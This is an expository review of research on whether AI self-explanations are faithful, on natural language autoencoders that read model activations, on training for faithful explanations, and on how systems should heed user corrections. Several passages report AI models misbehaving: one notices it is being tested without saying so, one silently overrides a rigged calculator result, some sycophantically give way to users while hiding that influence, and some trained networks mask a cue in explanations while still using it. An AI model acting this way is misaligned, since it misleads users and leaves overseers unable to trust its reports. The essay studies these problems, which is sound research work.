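In every family, models' own explanations helped predictors more than another model's did, even when the other model was stronger. Mayne and colleagues take this as evidence of self-knowledge. But in the same table, explanations from a model with no access to the one it was explaining gave roughly nine-tenths of the benefit. Most of the help probably came from reasons that any competent model would give for the same answer.

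### Whether prediction is enough

Mayne and colleagues use prediction to test faithfulness, reasoning that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict the model's behaviour on related inputs. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) describes simulatability, the usefulness of an explanation for such predictions, as a special case of faithfulness in which a person or a language model makes the predictions. *Self-CTRL* (2026) defends simulatability on practical grounds. If a model truthfully explained that it refuses a request if and only if it contains the word "bomb", its policy would be poor, but the explanation would be valuable because anyone could see when the model would refuse too much or too little.

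The argument works well in one direction, because an explanation that leads careful readers to expect the wrong behaviour has usually misdescribed what the model responds to, as GPT-5.2's principle of not intervening did. But a true explanation may also lead to wrong predictions if it is too complicated for the reader to apply, or if the model's behaviour is partly random.

Accurate predictions don't show that an explanation is faithful to the model. The school method of addition predicts the model's answer to every sum it gets right, yet the model didn't use that method. Explanations written by other models also predicted behaviour well without describing the process that produced it. And an explanation that predicts well for patients who differ in two details may predict poorly for patients who differ in five.

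How much this matters depends on what the reader wants to change. Alice changes only words and their weights, so an explanation that correctly predicts the results is nearly enough for her. An engineer who wants to repair the model's internal calculation needs a description of the calculation itself. So does anyone worried that a model might behave differently in untested situations.

### Turning internal states into text

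One attempt to describe the inside of a model in ordinary language doesn't rely on the model's own explanation at all. While it processes a text, a language model represents each word or part of a word internally as a long list of numbers, called activations. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train one copy of the model, the verbalizer, to turn these numbers into a short description. They train another copy, the reconstructor, to turn the description back into numbers. A description counts as good if the numbers survive the round trip:

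error = average of ‖h − R(V(h))‖²

Here h is the original activation, V the verbalizer and R the reconstructor. The quality measure is the share of the variation in activations that the reconstructions recover. It is 0 if the reconstructor always guesses the average activation and 1 if it is perfect. The published versions reach 0.6 to 0.8.

This formula does not require readable English, so the researchers first train both copies on Claude's summaries of the text the model had read up to that point. They then penalize the verbalizer for straying too far from the style of those summaries.

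The descriptions have helped in several investigations at Anthropic. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The descriptions kept referring to Russian long before the answer began, so the researchers suspected, and then found, faulty training examples that paired translated questions with untranslated answers. In another case, the researchers rigged a calculator to return 492 for a problem whose answer is 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that the model had worked out the answer before using the calculator, and a separate method supported this.

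The method may also reveal when a model recognizes that it is being tested but doesn't write this down, which matters because it might behave differently outside a test. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the descriptions showed signs of this on 26% of the problems in a popular programming test, but in less than 1% of ordinary conversations.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warn that the descriptions contain many false statements. Some quote phrases that don't occur in the text. Statements are more reliable when they concern general themes rather than details, and when they recur at several positions rather than appearing once. The researchers therefore use the descriptions to form hypotheses, which they check by other means.

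### Identifying a state without describing it

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, object to judging a description by whether the activation can be reconstructed from it. Successful reconstruction shows that the description contains enough information to identify the activation, but not that what it says about the activation is true.

They imagine a description that lists the words a state responds to, such as "sorry" and "unfortunately", and then adds that the model is choosing to soften bad news. If the list of words is enough for the reconstructor to find the right numbers, the statement about softening bad news adds nothing to the score. Deleting it, or replacing it with the claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class, would change the score only to the extent that the new wording changed the reconstruction. An experiment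 like the one with Texas and California would distinguish these descriptions, because they imply different effects when the state changes.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' measurements fit this account. Deleting a true statement about the text hurt the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but false statements related to the text helped more than unrelated ones. This is expected if the reconstructor rewards closeness to the right subject. If it rewarded truth, false statements should also have become rarer during training, but they didn't. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites a similar result from a closely related system built by Chalnev. That system's descriptions identified the right activation among 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, but simple classifiers applied directly to the activations were better at recognizing what they contained.

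Defenders can cite experiments that go beyond the round trip. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet about a carrot and found "rabbit" in the description before the model had written the second line. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description, along with related words. They then turned the old and new versions into numbers and added the difference between them to the model's activations. The new ending took effect about half the time. In another experiment, changing "reward" to "penalty" altered which numbers the model chose.

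Šekrst and Geld accept that these experiments show a causal connection between the state and the output, but deny that they settle what the state is, since a belief, a representation of the instructions and a tendency towards certain outputs might all produce the same results. They also note that such checks are least available where people most want to use the method, for example to find out whether a model suspects it is being tested. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues showed that signs of suspicion became rarer when they made the tests more realistic, but the same would have happened if the state only reflected how artificial a prompt looked.

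The objection is a sound criticism of the training target, and it means that nobody should treat a description as the model's own account of itself. It doesn't undermine findings that researchers have confirmed separately, such as the faulty Russian examples.

A broader practical test has been less encouraging. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, had a language model look for odd behaviour in other models and edit the prompts to find the cause. In one case, Gemma-3-27B misread a short piece of code that multiplies a random fraction by a value called "max", rounds down and adds a value called "min". With "max" set to 10 and "min" set to 2, the result lies between 2 and 11, but the model answered 2 to 9 in 26 of 30 attempts. The names caused the error, which occurred only once in 30 attempts after the researchers renamed the values "a" and "b".

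The researchers then asked Claude Opus 4.8 to predict which edits would change a model's behaviour. It did no better with descriptions from a natural language autoencoder than with the conversation alone, and two other tools for reading activations didn't help either. The descriptions usually mentioned both the relevant detail and the behaviour, but they said that the detail caused the behaviour in only 0.6% of the cases where an edit changed it. Similar tools had helped in earlier studies, where researchers had trained a secret or an odd habit into a model. A planted secret stands out because nothing in the conversation accounts for it, whereas the causes in this study were already in the conversation.

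In the newest study, *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (November 2026), Bazzani and Mossing found that descriptions can reveal information a model has but doesn't report well. The small model Qwen3-8B was nearly always better at naming a writer's age group, native language or historical period when it read descriptions of its own activations than when it read the text itself. But neither longer training nor an improved design made the descriptions more informative about whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer. Longer training also made some other results worse. For example, the descriptions less often mentioned a plausible method for solving a mathematics problem.

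Bazzani and Mossing also reduced the number of false statements by rewarding true ones and penalizing false ones in a short final stage of training. When they did this throughout training, the descriptions became vague and full of hedges. The rewards covered only statements that a judge could check against the text, so they don't address Šekrst and Geld's concern about statements describing what the model is doing.

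### Training models to explain themselves faithfully

Since ordinary training doesn't reward faithful explanations, several groups have tried to add such a reward. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, insert cues into questions, such as a statement that a Stanford professor favours one answer. A second language model reads the first model's reasoning and predicts what it would have answered without the cue. If the prediction is wrong, the first model rewrites its reasoning to state how the cue affected it, and is trained on the new version. The aim is to make the model disclose the cue's influence, rather than to remove that influence.

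The researchers scored the second model as a monitor that has to detect the influence of cues:

score = √(share of influenced answers detected × share of uninfluenced answers cleared)

A monitor that reported an influence every time would score zero, because it would never rule one out. Training raised the score by 35 points on questions with cues. On general questions, where the second model had to predict answers to related questions, accuracy rose by only 2 points. The training also didn't carry over to cues against an answer rather than for one. It is apparently much easier to train a model to report a familiar kind of cue than to explain itself well in general.

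Cheah and colleagues used a simpler reward. They inserted a word or an opinion into a question, for example changing "Jordan stayed late at the office" to "Jordan secretly stayed late at the office", and checked whether the answer changed. They rewarded the model for mentioning the insertion in its explanation if the insertion had changed the answer, and for leaving it out if it hadn't. Before training, mentions of an insertion were almost uncorrelated with its influence on the answer in the two small models they tested. After training, the correlations for the two models were 0.54 and 0.40 for inserted words, and 0.66 and 0.61 for inserted opinions.

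They also trained models only to answer yes or no when asked whether an insertion had changed their answer. The models learned to do this, but their explanations still did not mention the influences they could now detect. A model can therefore have usable information about its own behaviour and leave it out of its explanations unless training rewards including it.

These gains carried over to new sets of questions but hardly to new kinds of influence. When trained only on inserted words, one model improved slightly on opinions, to a correlation of 0.18, and the other didn't. The explanations also became shorter, which lowers the risk of a false mention but gives readers less information. Cheah and colleagues identified which insertions mattered before training and never updated the list, so some of the improvement may come from changes in the models' answers rather than in their explanations.

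*Self-CTRL* proposes rewarding any explanation that helps an outsider predict the model, which would cover more than planted words. Karvonen and colleagues tested training on more varied behaviour. They used the results of their prompt edits to train two models, each to predict whether a given edit would change its own behaviour. Both improved on conversations from a different source and on questions with hints, although the training had not targeted hints. Their accuracy came close to that of Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model that predicted their behaviour from outside.

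This success doesn't seem to depend on self-knowledge. When Karvonen and colleagues trained two small models on data about each other, each predicted the other as well as the other predicted itself. This appears to contradict Mayne and colleagues, but their outside models had seen only one answer from the model they were explaining, while Karvonen and colleagues' models had studied many examples of its behaviour. If models do have an advantage in explaining themselves, it may be small enough for an outside model to make up by studying their behaviour.

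Training on open explanations worked less well than training on yes-or-no predictions. The larger of the two models went from 59% to 68% accuracy at recognizing when a hint had influenced it, but the smaller one didn't improve. On other behaviour, the trained models' explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because the explanations described the effects of particular changes confidently and often wrongly. For now, a user will probably learn more by asking a model about one specific change than by asking it to explain itself, and more still by making the change and running the model again.

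## What it means to heed a correction, and when a system should not

Changing one detail and running a model again shows what the change does to a single answer. Someone who corrects a system usually expects more, namely that it will stop making that kind of mistake. Kulesza and colleagues wrote that systems should always honour user feedback, but they did not spell out how far a correction should reach. Suppose Alice moves Bob's hockey message from his folder to the sports folder. Her email program could do any of five things, each of which goes further than the one above it:

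| What the program does | Example of a program that goes no further |
|---|---|
| Acknowledges the correction | It displays "Thanks for your feedback" and leaves the message where it was |
| Applies it to the case at hand | It moves the message but misfiles Bob's next one about hockey |
| Extends it to similar cases | It files Bob's hockey messages correctly for a few weeks, until newer training data outweighs the correction |
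| Keeps it over time | It goes on filing them correctly, but Alice can't see which messages her correction moved |
| Shows its effect | It also marks every message whose folder changed |

EluciDebug was designed to do all five. It rescaled its priors so that corrections would last, and it used arrows to show what each correction had changed. Many people assume that other systems do nearly as much. In the study of hockey and baseball messages, Smith-Renner and colleagues asked users of the weaker classifier how it would now label a message that it had got wrong earlier. The classifier had not changed for any of them, but 82% of the 118 people who had given feedback expected the right label, as did 53% of the 60 who had given none. Some of those who had given none explained that such programs learn from their own mistakes. A designer whose system applies corrections only once, or only stores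 them, therefore has to tell users so.

### Why users might stop correcting

The original argument for the principle is that people stop making corrections if a system seems to disregard them, and the system then loses the information it needs to improve. Kulesza and colleagues also cited earlier research on debugging tools, which suggested that people are unlikely to keep using a technique that doesn't seem useful after a few attempts. But their evidence about ignored feedback came from one field study of a thermostat.

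In *Learning from a Learning Thermostat*, Yang and Newman (2013) studied the Nest, a thermostat that builds a heating and cooling schedule from the temperature changes people make. In 2012 they interviewed 23 people from 19 American households, ten of which also kept a diary for about three weeks. Most participants were men with technical skills and an interest in new gadgets.

Some users complained that the thermostat ignored them. One called it "arrogant" because it would not stay at the temperature they had chosen for the evening. Another couldn't work out how it learned and decided it was easier to set the schedule by hand.

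Others had the opposite complaint. One man turned the temperature down while his pregnant daughter was visiting, and the thermostat learned this as a daily setting. He said, "I feel like I've lost control over it," and was thinking of uninstalling it. A second man adjusted the temperature constantly in the first week because it was fun, then found that the thermostat had learned every change. He erased the schedule and then limited himself to three changes a day. A third set the schedule manually to keep the thermostat from learning his family's choices, which he thought were wasteful.

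These last two men are among the study's clearest cases of people deliberately limiting what a system could learn from them, and they did it because the thermostat followed its input too closely. Yang and Newman did not count anyone's corrections over time, so they could not show that being ignored makes people give up. Many participants corrected a bad schedule themselves and left the learning on as long as it didn't drastically alter what they had set. Most also paid less attention to the schedule once they were settled with it, so people may make fewer corrections because they are content.

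The study is therefore weak evidence for the claim Kulesza and colleagues drew from it. It is better evidence that people want a system to separate two of the steps in the table. They wanted the thermostat to apply every change immediately, but to extend only some changes to other days.

### What happens when a system doesn't follow instructions

The airline study comes closer to testing the argument, because one of its three topic models followed instructions less closely than the others, and people using it stopped work sooner. Delay alone does not explain this, since updates averaged 19 seconds with that model and 15 and 20 seconds with the other two. One user of a model that generally followed instructions well still remembered a word that stayed where it was "even though I tried it three times".

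Smith-Renner and colleagues also measured how closely each version followed each kind of instruction, where 1 means exactly, and asked people to rate the same thing from 1 to 7:

| Instruction | Closeness, least responsive version | Closeness, other two | Users' rating, least responsive version | Users' rating, other two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add a word to a theme | 0.62 | 0.96 and 0.99 | 4.6 | 6.5 and 6.1 |
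| Change the order of words | 0.06 | 0.53 and 0.67 | 2.9 | 5.2 and 4.9 |
| Create a theme from chosen words | 0.53 | 1.00 and 1.00 | 6.1 | 6.3 and 6.0 |

Users noticed when a single word failed to appear or move. But when they created a theme and only about half of their chosen words ended up in it, they were as satisfied as users whose words were all included. Smith-Renner and colleagues suggest that people find it hard to tell a perfect result from one that is good enough. Whether users feel heeded therefore depends on what they can easily check, and they can be wrong.

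Following instructions closely can also lower the quality of a model's themes. *Why Didn't You Listen to Me?* (Kumar, Smith-Renner and colleagues, 2019) had compared the same kinds of topic model with simulated users. The methods that gave users better control produced themes of lower quality than the method that gave them less. With real users the trade-off was less clear. The two versions that followed instructions closely ended with average coherence scores of 7.4 and 5.7, and the least responsive one with 7.0. A designer may have to choose between control and quality with a particular algorithm, but one version tested with real users did well on both.

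### Inviting corrections can lower trust

Psychologists have found that people trust a team leader more if the leader considers their input, and less if the leader invites it and then ignores it. Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2020), in *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust*, expected the same pattern with software. They showed 153 people three rounds of 30 photographs in which a program had supposedly drawn boxes around human faces. In each round, some boxes were wrong or missing.

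About half the participants only marked each result as right or wrong. The others also deleted and redrew boxes, and were told that the program would learn from these corrections between rounds, but the researchers had drawn all the program's boxes beforehand. Depending on the group, the program's accuracy rose from 70% to 90%, stayed at 80% or fell from 90% to 70%, so everyone saw 18 errors in total.

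People who corrected the boxes trusted the program less and thought it less accurate than people who only marked the results, whether its accuracy rose, stayed the same or fell. The difference was small, accounting for about 5% of the variation in trust. If people responded to software as they do to team leaders, those who saw the program improve after their corrections should have trusted it more.

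The two groups differed both in what they did and in what they believed about the program. A later experiment by Honeycutt and colleagues separated these factors, using two new groups and the data from two groups in the 2020 study. Telling people that the program was learning from them made no significant difference to any of the ratings. People who redrew boxes were more likely to feel that the program had got worse. The researchers also describe these people as trusting the program less, but the difference was not statistically significant, so the 2020 result is less secure than it first appeared.

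Neither experiment contradicts the argument about discouraged users. Everyone had to give feedback on every image, so nobody could stop, and trust differs from willingness to make corrections. But the experiments are evidence against the hope that asking for corrections will itself make people think better of a system. When a designer wants users to fix plain errors, asking them to do so is at least as likely to make them think worse of it.

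### Controls that please without working

Other research has found benefits in giving people control. In 2018 Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey reported that people are more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts, even slightly. Such a change corrects the case at hand, and the algorithm need not learn from it. Honeycutt and colleagues also describe a study in which people who could adjust the settings of a program that recommended academic papers judged the same recommendations to be more relevant.

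People may even value a control that does nothing. Smith-Renner and colleagues cite research in which controls increased satisfaction with opaque systems whether or not they worked, as long as users couldn't easily check. In the face-detection experiments, participants' corrections had no effect. Participants in the later experiment who had been told that their corrections would have an effect gave an average rating of 4.7 out of 7 to the statement that the system correctly used their feedback.

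The better reason to honour corrections is that people make them to get a result. Alice wants her mail sorted, and although a fake control might keep her making corrections, Bob's messages would still go to the wrong folder. Keeping people motivated is a weaker reason, because a convincing imitation would do that just as well. Kulesza and colleagues warned only about a system that "appears to disregard" feedback. A fake control would also fail once the program explained itself truthfully. Smith-Renner and colleagues give the example of someone who tells a model to ignore the colour of houses when it predicts their prices. If a later explanation cites colour, she will know that the model is still using it.

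### When a new correction contradicts an old one

Suppose Alice files 20 of Bob's hockey messages in the sports folder over the winter. In spring she leaves the sports pool and starts filing new ones in Bob's folder instead. If her program weights every label equally and follows the majority, she will have to correct it 21 times before it changes. For weeks it will seem to ignore her, even though it is counting every correction.

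The program could instead halve the weight of a label every month. Labels from three months ago would then count for one-eighth of their original weight:

20 × (1/2)³ = 2.5

Three new labels would now outvote the old ones. But the same rule would weaken corrections that Alice meant to be permanent, such as one about a tax notice that arrives once a year. And if she moved three hockey messages to Bob's folder only because she was planning a trip with him, the program would wrongly treat this as a change of mind.

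No choice of weights solves this, because the labels don't show whether Alice has a new rule or is making an exception. Yang and Newman propose "exception flagging" for the same problem with thermostats. The system would learn from ordinary input without asking, and people would mark the occasional change it should not learn from. The man with the visiting daughter could then have turned the temperature down for her without changing the schedule. Yang and Newman admit that people may not recognize an exception at the time, and that it is unclear when a system should ask them to look back.

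Microsoft's guidelines for human-AI interaction, which Saleema Amershi and colleagues published in 2019, advise designers to update and adapt cautiously. A cautious system will sometimes change less than a user asked for, which seems to conflict with always honouring feedback. A program can follow both principles if it applies them to different steps. It can immediately move the message Alice is looking at, which disrupts nothing, and wait for more evidence before it refiles 200 others.

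The airline study gives some reason for caution about wider changes. Adding a word to one theme could alter others that the user hadn't touched. Twelve of the 95 people mentioned these side effects as unexpected, and they disagreed about whether the effects were good. One thought it was "cool" that the word list updated itself, while another was annoyed that a word they had removed turned up in a different theme.

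### When the correction is mistaken

Whether a user can be mistaken depends on what she is correcting. If Alice says that a message belongs in the sports folder, she is right by definition, because the folders are hers. The principle was written with such cases in mind. But in explanatory debugging she also corrects the program's reasons, and she can be wrong about those. If she raises the weight of "ice" to catch more hockey messages, the program might also send warnings about icy roads to the sports folder, in which case following her instruction would defeat her purpose.

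A program could handle this by comparing the instruction with the labels she has already given. It might apply the new weight, tell her that seven messages she had filed elsewhere would now count as sports, and offer to undo the change. EluciDebug did something similar, with arrows that showed whether the number of correctly classified messages in each folder had risen or fallen. People need such help. In the airline study, almost everyone believed they had improved their model, but fewer than half had done so by the automatic measure. However, that measure uses only the top words in each theme and averages across all the themes, while a user may care about just a few of them. A system that overruled people because of such a score could therefore be wrong more often than they were.

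Other corrections concern matters of fact. Whether a region of a photograph contains a face doesn't depend on what the user prefers, so the only reason for a system to accept a false correction is that the user made it. A more accurate system has more correct answers that a mistaken user could change, and it gains less from accepting every correction. When Smith-Renner and colleagues applied people's feedback to their stronger hockey classifier, average accuracy rose only from 94.4% to 95.1% with labels and 95.8% with suggested words, compared with gains of seven to ten percentage points for the weaker one.

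### When other people share the model

Kulesza and colleagues wrote for software that belongs to one person. Each participant in their experiment had a separate classifier, so a bad correction could harm only the person who made it. In the thermostat study, a bad correction could also harm others, because a household has one temperature and several people who want to set it. The man who kept his family's changes out of the schedule blocked their feedback so that the thermostat would follow his.

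Some conflicts disappear if each person has a separate layer of corrections on top of a shared model. If one employee marks the company newsletter as junk, the filter can hide it from her and still deliver it to everyone else. This works for preferences about results that affect only one person, but not for a room that can only be at one temperature or for a hospital's diagnostic model. If a clinician tells the model to raise fewer false alarms, her own ward may benefit while another misses more cases of pneumonia.

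In cases like these, "always" cannot mean that every correction takes effect, because two people may ask for opposite things. Somebody has to decide whose corrections count and test how each one would affect everyone before applying it to the shared model. In the meantime, the clinician can still overrule the model's output for her own patient. As with Alice's folders, applying a correction to one case is much easier to justify than extending it to all similar ones.

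### Giving way and failing to listen

The problem is more acute for language models because people correct them in conversation, often about facts. A model can abandon a right answer because the user objects, which researchers call sycophancy when the model favors the user's views over the truth. It can also keep a wrong answer after a valid correction, sometimes with an apology that makes the correction appear to have worked.

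Neither failure can be measured by counting how often a model changes its mind. Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 80 right. A well-informed user objects to 15 of the 20 wrong answers, each time supplying the right one, and mistakenly objects to ten right answers. A poorly informed user objects to five wrong answers and 20 right ones. Both make 25 objections, but the final number of right answers differs:

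| How the model responds to objections | Well-informed user | Poorly informed user |
|---|---|---|
| Always gives way | 85 | 65 |
| Never gives way | 80 | 80 |
| Gives way only when the objection is right | 95 | 85 |

A model that always gives way heeds every correction in the literal sense, but its final answers are only as good as the user's objections. Rejecting every correction protects a model from bad objections but also stops it from using good ones. Training a model only to stand firm, or only to be more receptive, would move it from one of these extremes towards the other. To do better, it has to assess whether each objection is valid. A fair test therefore has to measure separately how often the model keeps right answers under mistaken objections and how often it fixes wrong ones after valid objections.

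The tests of self-explanation with planted hints are relevant to the first figure, because a user's opinion alone was enough to change some models' answers, and the models' written reasoning often didn't mention that opinion. A user who sees the answer change may then believe that the model found a reason to agree with her, when her opinion caused the change.

The second problem may partly explain why people in Wang and colleagues' study of comment filters stopped making progress with written instructions so soon. But the study doesn't show how much of this was due to the language model, since unclear instructions would have had the same effect.

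A system may also fail to retain a correction. When a user corrects a language model in conversation, the model's weights normally stay the same. The correction exists only as text that the model processes again before each reply, so its effect can weaken as more messages follow. The correction disappears in a new conversation unless the product has stored it, so even a model that acknowledged it and applied it perfectly can repeat the mistake the next day.

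### Answering every correction without obeying it

The strict version of the principle, in which every correction changes the system's later behaviour, is still reasonable for Alice's email because she decides what counts as correct, nobody else uses her classifier, and she can undo a change that turns out badly. Kulesza and colleagues defended the principle for that setting. A system that lacks any of these three features needs a weaker version.

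For systems that learn from everyday behaviour, Yang and Newman in effect propose obeying each instruction at once while letting people decide what the system should remember. Honeycutt and colleagues advise developers who don't want to lose users' trust to invite corrections that influence how a system behaves, rather than corrections that supply objective labels. Their experiments only partly support this, because the face and text tasks differed in how much the system explained as well as in the kind of feedback.

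Smith-Renner and colleagues put more weight on what users are told. They recommend that designers make clear how a model treats feedback, and that they offer explanations together with a means of correction. This leads to a version of the principle that can also cover facts and shared models, in which the system records every correction and tells the user what it did in response and why. The research on team leaders gives this some support, since people valued having their input considered, and a leader can consider a suggestion without adopting it.

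Nobody has yet compared a system that explains why it refuses a correction with one that obeys every correction, so it is unclear whether users would accept the refusal or find the system "arrogant", like the thermostat. Much would depend on whether the reason was true. A user given an invented reason is worse off than one whose correction is silently ignored, because she may then correct something that had no part in the decision.

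## Making a corrected reason change the model

A designer who wants to honour every correction still needs a way to apply it to the model. EluciDebug's users did this directly by adjusting the classifier's own word probabilities, but editing a heat map or a surrogate model leaves the original model unchanged.

*The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence* (Weld and Bansal, 2018) illustrates the difference with a model that predicted which patients would die of pneumonia. The model added up a separate contribution from each feature and from some pairs of features, and doctors could view each contribution as a graph. One graph showed that asthma lowered the predicted risk of death. Asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, but the asthma patients in the data had probably received quick and aggressive treatment. A doctor could correct the error by setting the asthma contribution to zero,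 and the predictions would change at once because the model calculated them from the same contributions that the graphs showed.

If the doctor makes the same edit in a surrogate, someone has to translate it into a change to the model that makes the decisions. Weld and Bansal think a general method for this is unlikely, because the mapping from the complex model to the simple one usually can't be reversed. One network might lower the predicted risk for everyone with asthma and another only for those under 60, yet a surrogate could give asthma the same weight in both cases. Setting that weight to zero would require different changes to the two networks, and the surrogate doesn't show what those changes are.

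An unfaithful explanation can also lead users to correct the wrong feature. If a network relies on the sender's signature but the explanation highlights "tonight", Alice will mark "tonight" as irrelevant and leave the signature alone. Her correction changes nothing if the network never used that word, and if the network used it a little, it may now rely on the signature even more. Teso and colleagues argue that asking for such corrections deceives users, teaches the machine nothing and wastes effort.

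Researchers have mostly avoided reversing the simplification. Some treat the correction as new information about the task and retrain the network to match it. Others build the network so that people can edit part of it directly.

### Penalizing the wrong reason

Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, added a penalty to the loss, the number that training tries to make as small as possible:

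loss = Σ −y(n,k) log ŷ(n,k) + λ₁ Σ (A(n,d) × g(n,d))² + λ₂ Σ θ(i)²

The first term, for right answers, is large when the network gives the correct class a low probability. Here y(n,k) is 1 if k is the correct class for input n and 0 otherwise, and ŷ(n,k) is the probability the network gives class k for that input.

The second term encourages right reasons. A(n,d) is 1 if a person has marked feature d of input n as irrelevant, and 0 otherwise. The input gradient, g(n,d), measures how sharply the network's output (the sum of the log probabilities of all classes) changes when that feature changes slightly. The last term is a standard one that keeps the network's weights θ small. λ₁ and λ₂ set how much the second and last terms count.

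In most of the experiments λ₁ was 1,000, so a marked pixel with a gradient of 0.03 adds 1,000 × 0.03², or 0.9, to the loss. Giving the correct class a probability of only 41% would add about as much. An unmarked pixel adds nothing, however large its gradient. Ross and colleagues penalized wrong reasons instead of rewarding right ones because nobody knows in advance how large the gradient of a relevant feature should be.

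Unlike a surrogate, the gradient is a property of the network itself, so reducing it changes how the network responds. But the gradient describes only the effect of small changes to the input. A network's output can stay the same when a pixel varies slightly and still change when the pixel goes from black to white, so training could minimize the penalty without removing the fault.

To test the method, Ross and colleagues added a false cue to images of handwritten digits, a small grey square in one corner. In the training images the square's shade depended on the digit, but in the test images it was random. The network scored 96% on ordinary digits and only 55% on the test images with squares. When the researchers marked the squares as irrelevant in every training image, accuracy returned to its ordinary level. This showed, without relying on the network's explanations, that it had stopped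 depending on the squares.

People may not need to mark every image. In another experiment, small coloured images fitted two rules equally well, one about the corners and one about the top row, and the network always learned the corner rule. Marking the corners as irrelevant in about 1,000 images, or 5% of the data, made it learn the top-row rule. Fifty marked images were enough if every training step included some of them.

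### Adding counterexamples

Teso and Kersting (2018), in *Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?*, change the training data and leave the loss alone. Their procedure, CAIPI, repeats four steps:

1. The program picks an unlabelled example that it is likely to learn from, predicts its label and explains the prediction with LIME.
2. The user checks both. If the label is wrong, she corrects it. If the label is right but the explanation includes something irrelevant, she marks that part.
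3. The program makes copies of the example, changes the marked part in each copy and keeps the label.
4. It adds the copies to the training data and trains the model again.

Suppose that Dana signed all ten hockey messages in Alice's training data and Tom signed all ten baseball messages. Alice marks the signature as irrelevant in every message, and the program makes copies with one of the two names chosen at random. On average, the training data then contains:

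| Copies per message | Hockey messages signed "Dana" | Baseball messages signed "Dana" | Share of "Dana" messages about hockey |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 100% |
| 1 | 15 | 5 | 75% |
| 3 | 25 | 15 | 62.5% |
| 5 | 35 | 25 | 58.3% |

"Puck" still occurs only in hockey messages, so it is now much better evidence than the signature. But the share never quite falls to 50%, where the signature would be useless, because the original messages stay in the data.

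Teso and Kersting tried this on pictures of clothing with the same kind of planted squares. Without corrections, the network scored 48% on test images with random shades. Adding one copy of each training image raised this to 82%, and adding more copies raised it above the 85% that the gradient penalty achieved. The method works with any model that can represent the corrected rule. On the coloured images, corrections had little effect on a classifier that tends to spread weight over many features, but they clearly steered a similar one that favours a few.

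### Whether the model drops the cue or hides it

Both methods aim to change a model's reasons, but a model could learn to produce better-looking explanations while still making decisions the same way. Friedrich, Stammer and colleagues (2022), in *A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior*, checked for this by comparing six correction methods and examining each corrected network with three kinds of explanation. The table shows three of the methods, tested on digits with planted squares. Its last three columns show how strongly each kind of explanation highlighted the square. A network trained without squares scored 98.8%.

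| Correction | Accuracy | Input gradients | GradCAM | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.9% | 23.1% | 38.7% | 59.8% |
| Penalty on input gradients | 98.8% | 0.0% | 13.3% | 32.1% |
| Penalty on GradCAM heat maps | 97.4% | 11.9% | 1.5% | 33.3% |
| Counterexamples | 98.9% | 7.3% | 14.7% | 36.9% |

The square almost vanished from whichever explanation the training had penalized, but remained visible in the others. Here the accuracy shows that the networks had largely stopped relying on the square. With photographs of skin lesions, the accuracy provided no such evidence. Penalizing GradCAM heat maps cut the score for the false cue in those maps from 35.2% to 0.9%, while accuracy stayed at 88.4%. Another penalty cut the GradCAM score to 5.4%, but the LIME score rose from 63.6% to 67.4%. Friedrich and colleagues took the cleaner heat maps as a sign that correction works even when accuracy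 doesn't improve, but they could equally mean that only the heat maps had changed.

The study also tested poor feedback. Marking only part of each square worked nearly as well as marking all of it, except with counterexamples, where the gain in accuracy on digits fell from 20 percentage points to 6.7. The gradient penalty needed only a few dozen marked images, and counterexamples needed considerably more. One method, CDEP, improved accuracy by 18.2 points with correct marks and by 17.8 points with arbitrary ones. A CDEP user would see the system improve after her corrections, even though what she marked made almost no difference.

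In *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026) tested more directly whether the reasons change. They placed pictures of clothing on photographic backgrounds and added one of three false cues: a coloured square in the corner, a type of background or a tint over the whole image. The cue matched the correct label in 50%, 80% or 95% of the training images, depending on the version. Two of their training methods constrained the network's heat maps to the clothing. A third showed the network copies of the images with only the clothing left in.

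Constraining the heat maps raised the share of highlighting that fell on the clothing by up to 14 percentage points on average, but raised average accuracy by at most 1.6 points when the cue was random. Training on the clothing alone raised accuracy by up to 4.8 points but improved the heat maps less. In tests on images that contained only the clothing or only the cue, training on the clothing alone shifted the networks most reliably from the cue to the clothing, especially for squares and backgrounds that strongly matched the label. It worked less well for tints, which can't be removed without changing the clothing too.

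In one case, a network trained with all the methods together relied less on the square, and its heat maps shifted to the clothing. But the heat maps also became less faithful, according to a test that removes the pixels they mark as important. Dembinsky and colleagues conclude that the training changed the explanation more than the network's behaviour.

These gains are much smaller than the rise from 55% to 96% in the first digit experiment, partly because the averages include weak cues, which leave little to correct. In the digit experiment, the shade of the square always matched the digit. Training can remove a false reason, but the results show that an explanation is poor evidence of this once training has optimized it. A better check is to change the cue in new inputs and see whether the answers change.

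### Finding the fault

According to the argument from control, people need faithful explanations to make corrections that work. These experiments test only part of that argument, because in most of them the researchers already knew the false cue and marked it themselves. The experiments show that a correct mark can change a model, but not that a user would know what to mark.

A result from Ross and colleagues shows how an unfaithful explanation can prevent a correction. They combined measurements of flowers with measurements of tumours, so that a network could use either to choose the class. The network averaged 92% accuracy, but only 81% on test data without the flower measurements, so it depended on them. In the example they examined, LIME identified only one important feature, a tumour measurement, so someone relying on LIME would have had no reason to mark the flower measurements. The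 input gradients highlighted them, and when the researchers penalized those features, the network performed almost equally well with and without them.

This supports the argument from control when a person is looking for the fault. But if she already knows what the model should ignore, she can mark it without an explanation, as people in the hockey study suggested useful words without seeing highlights.

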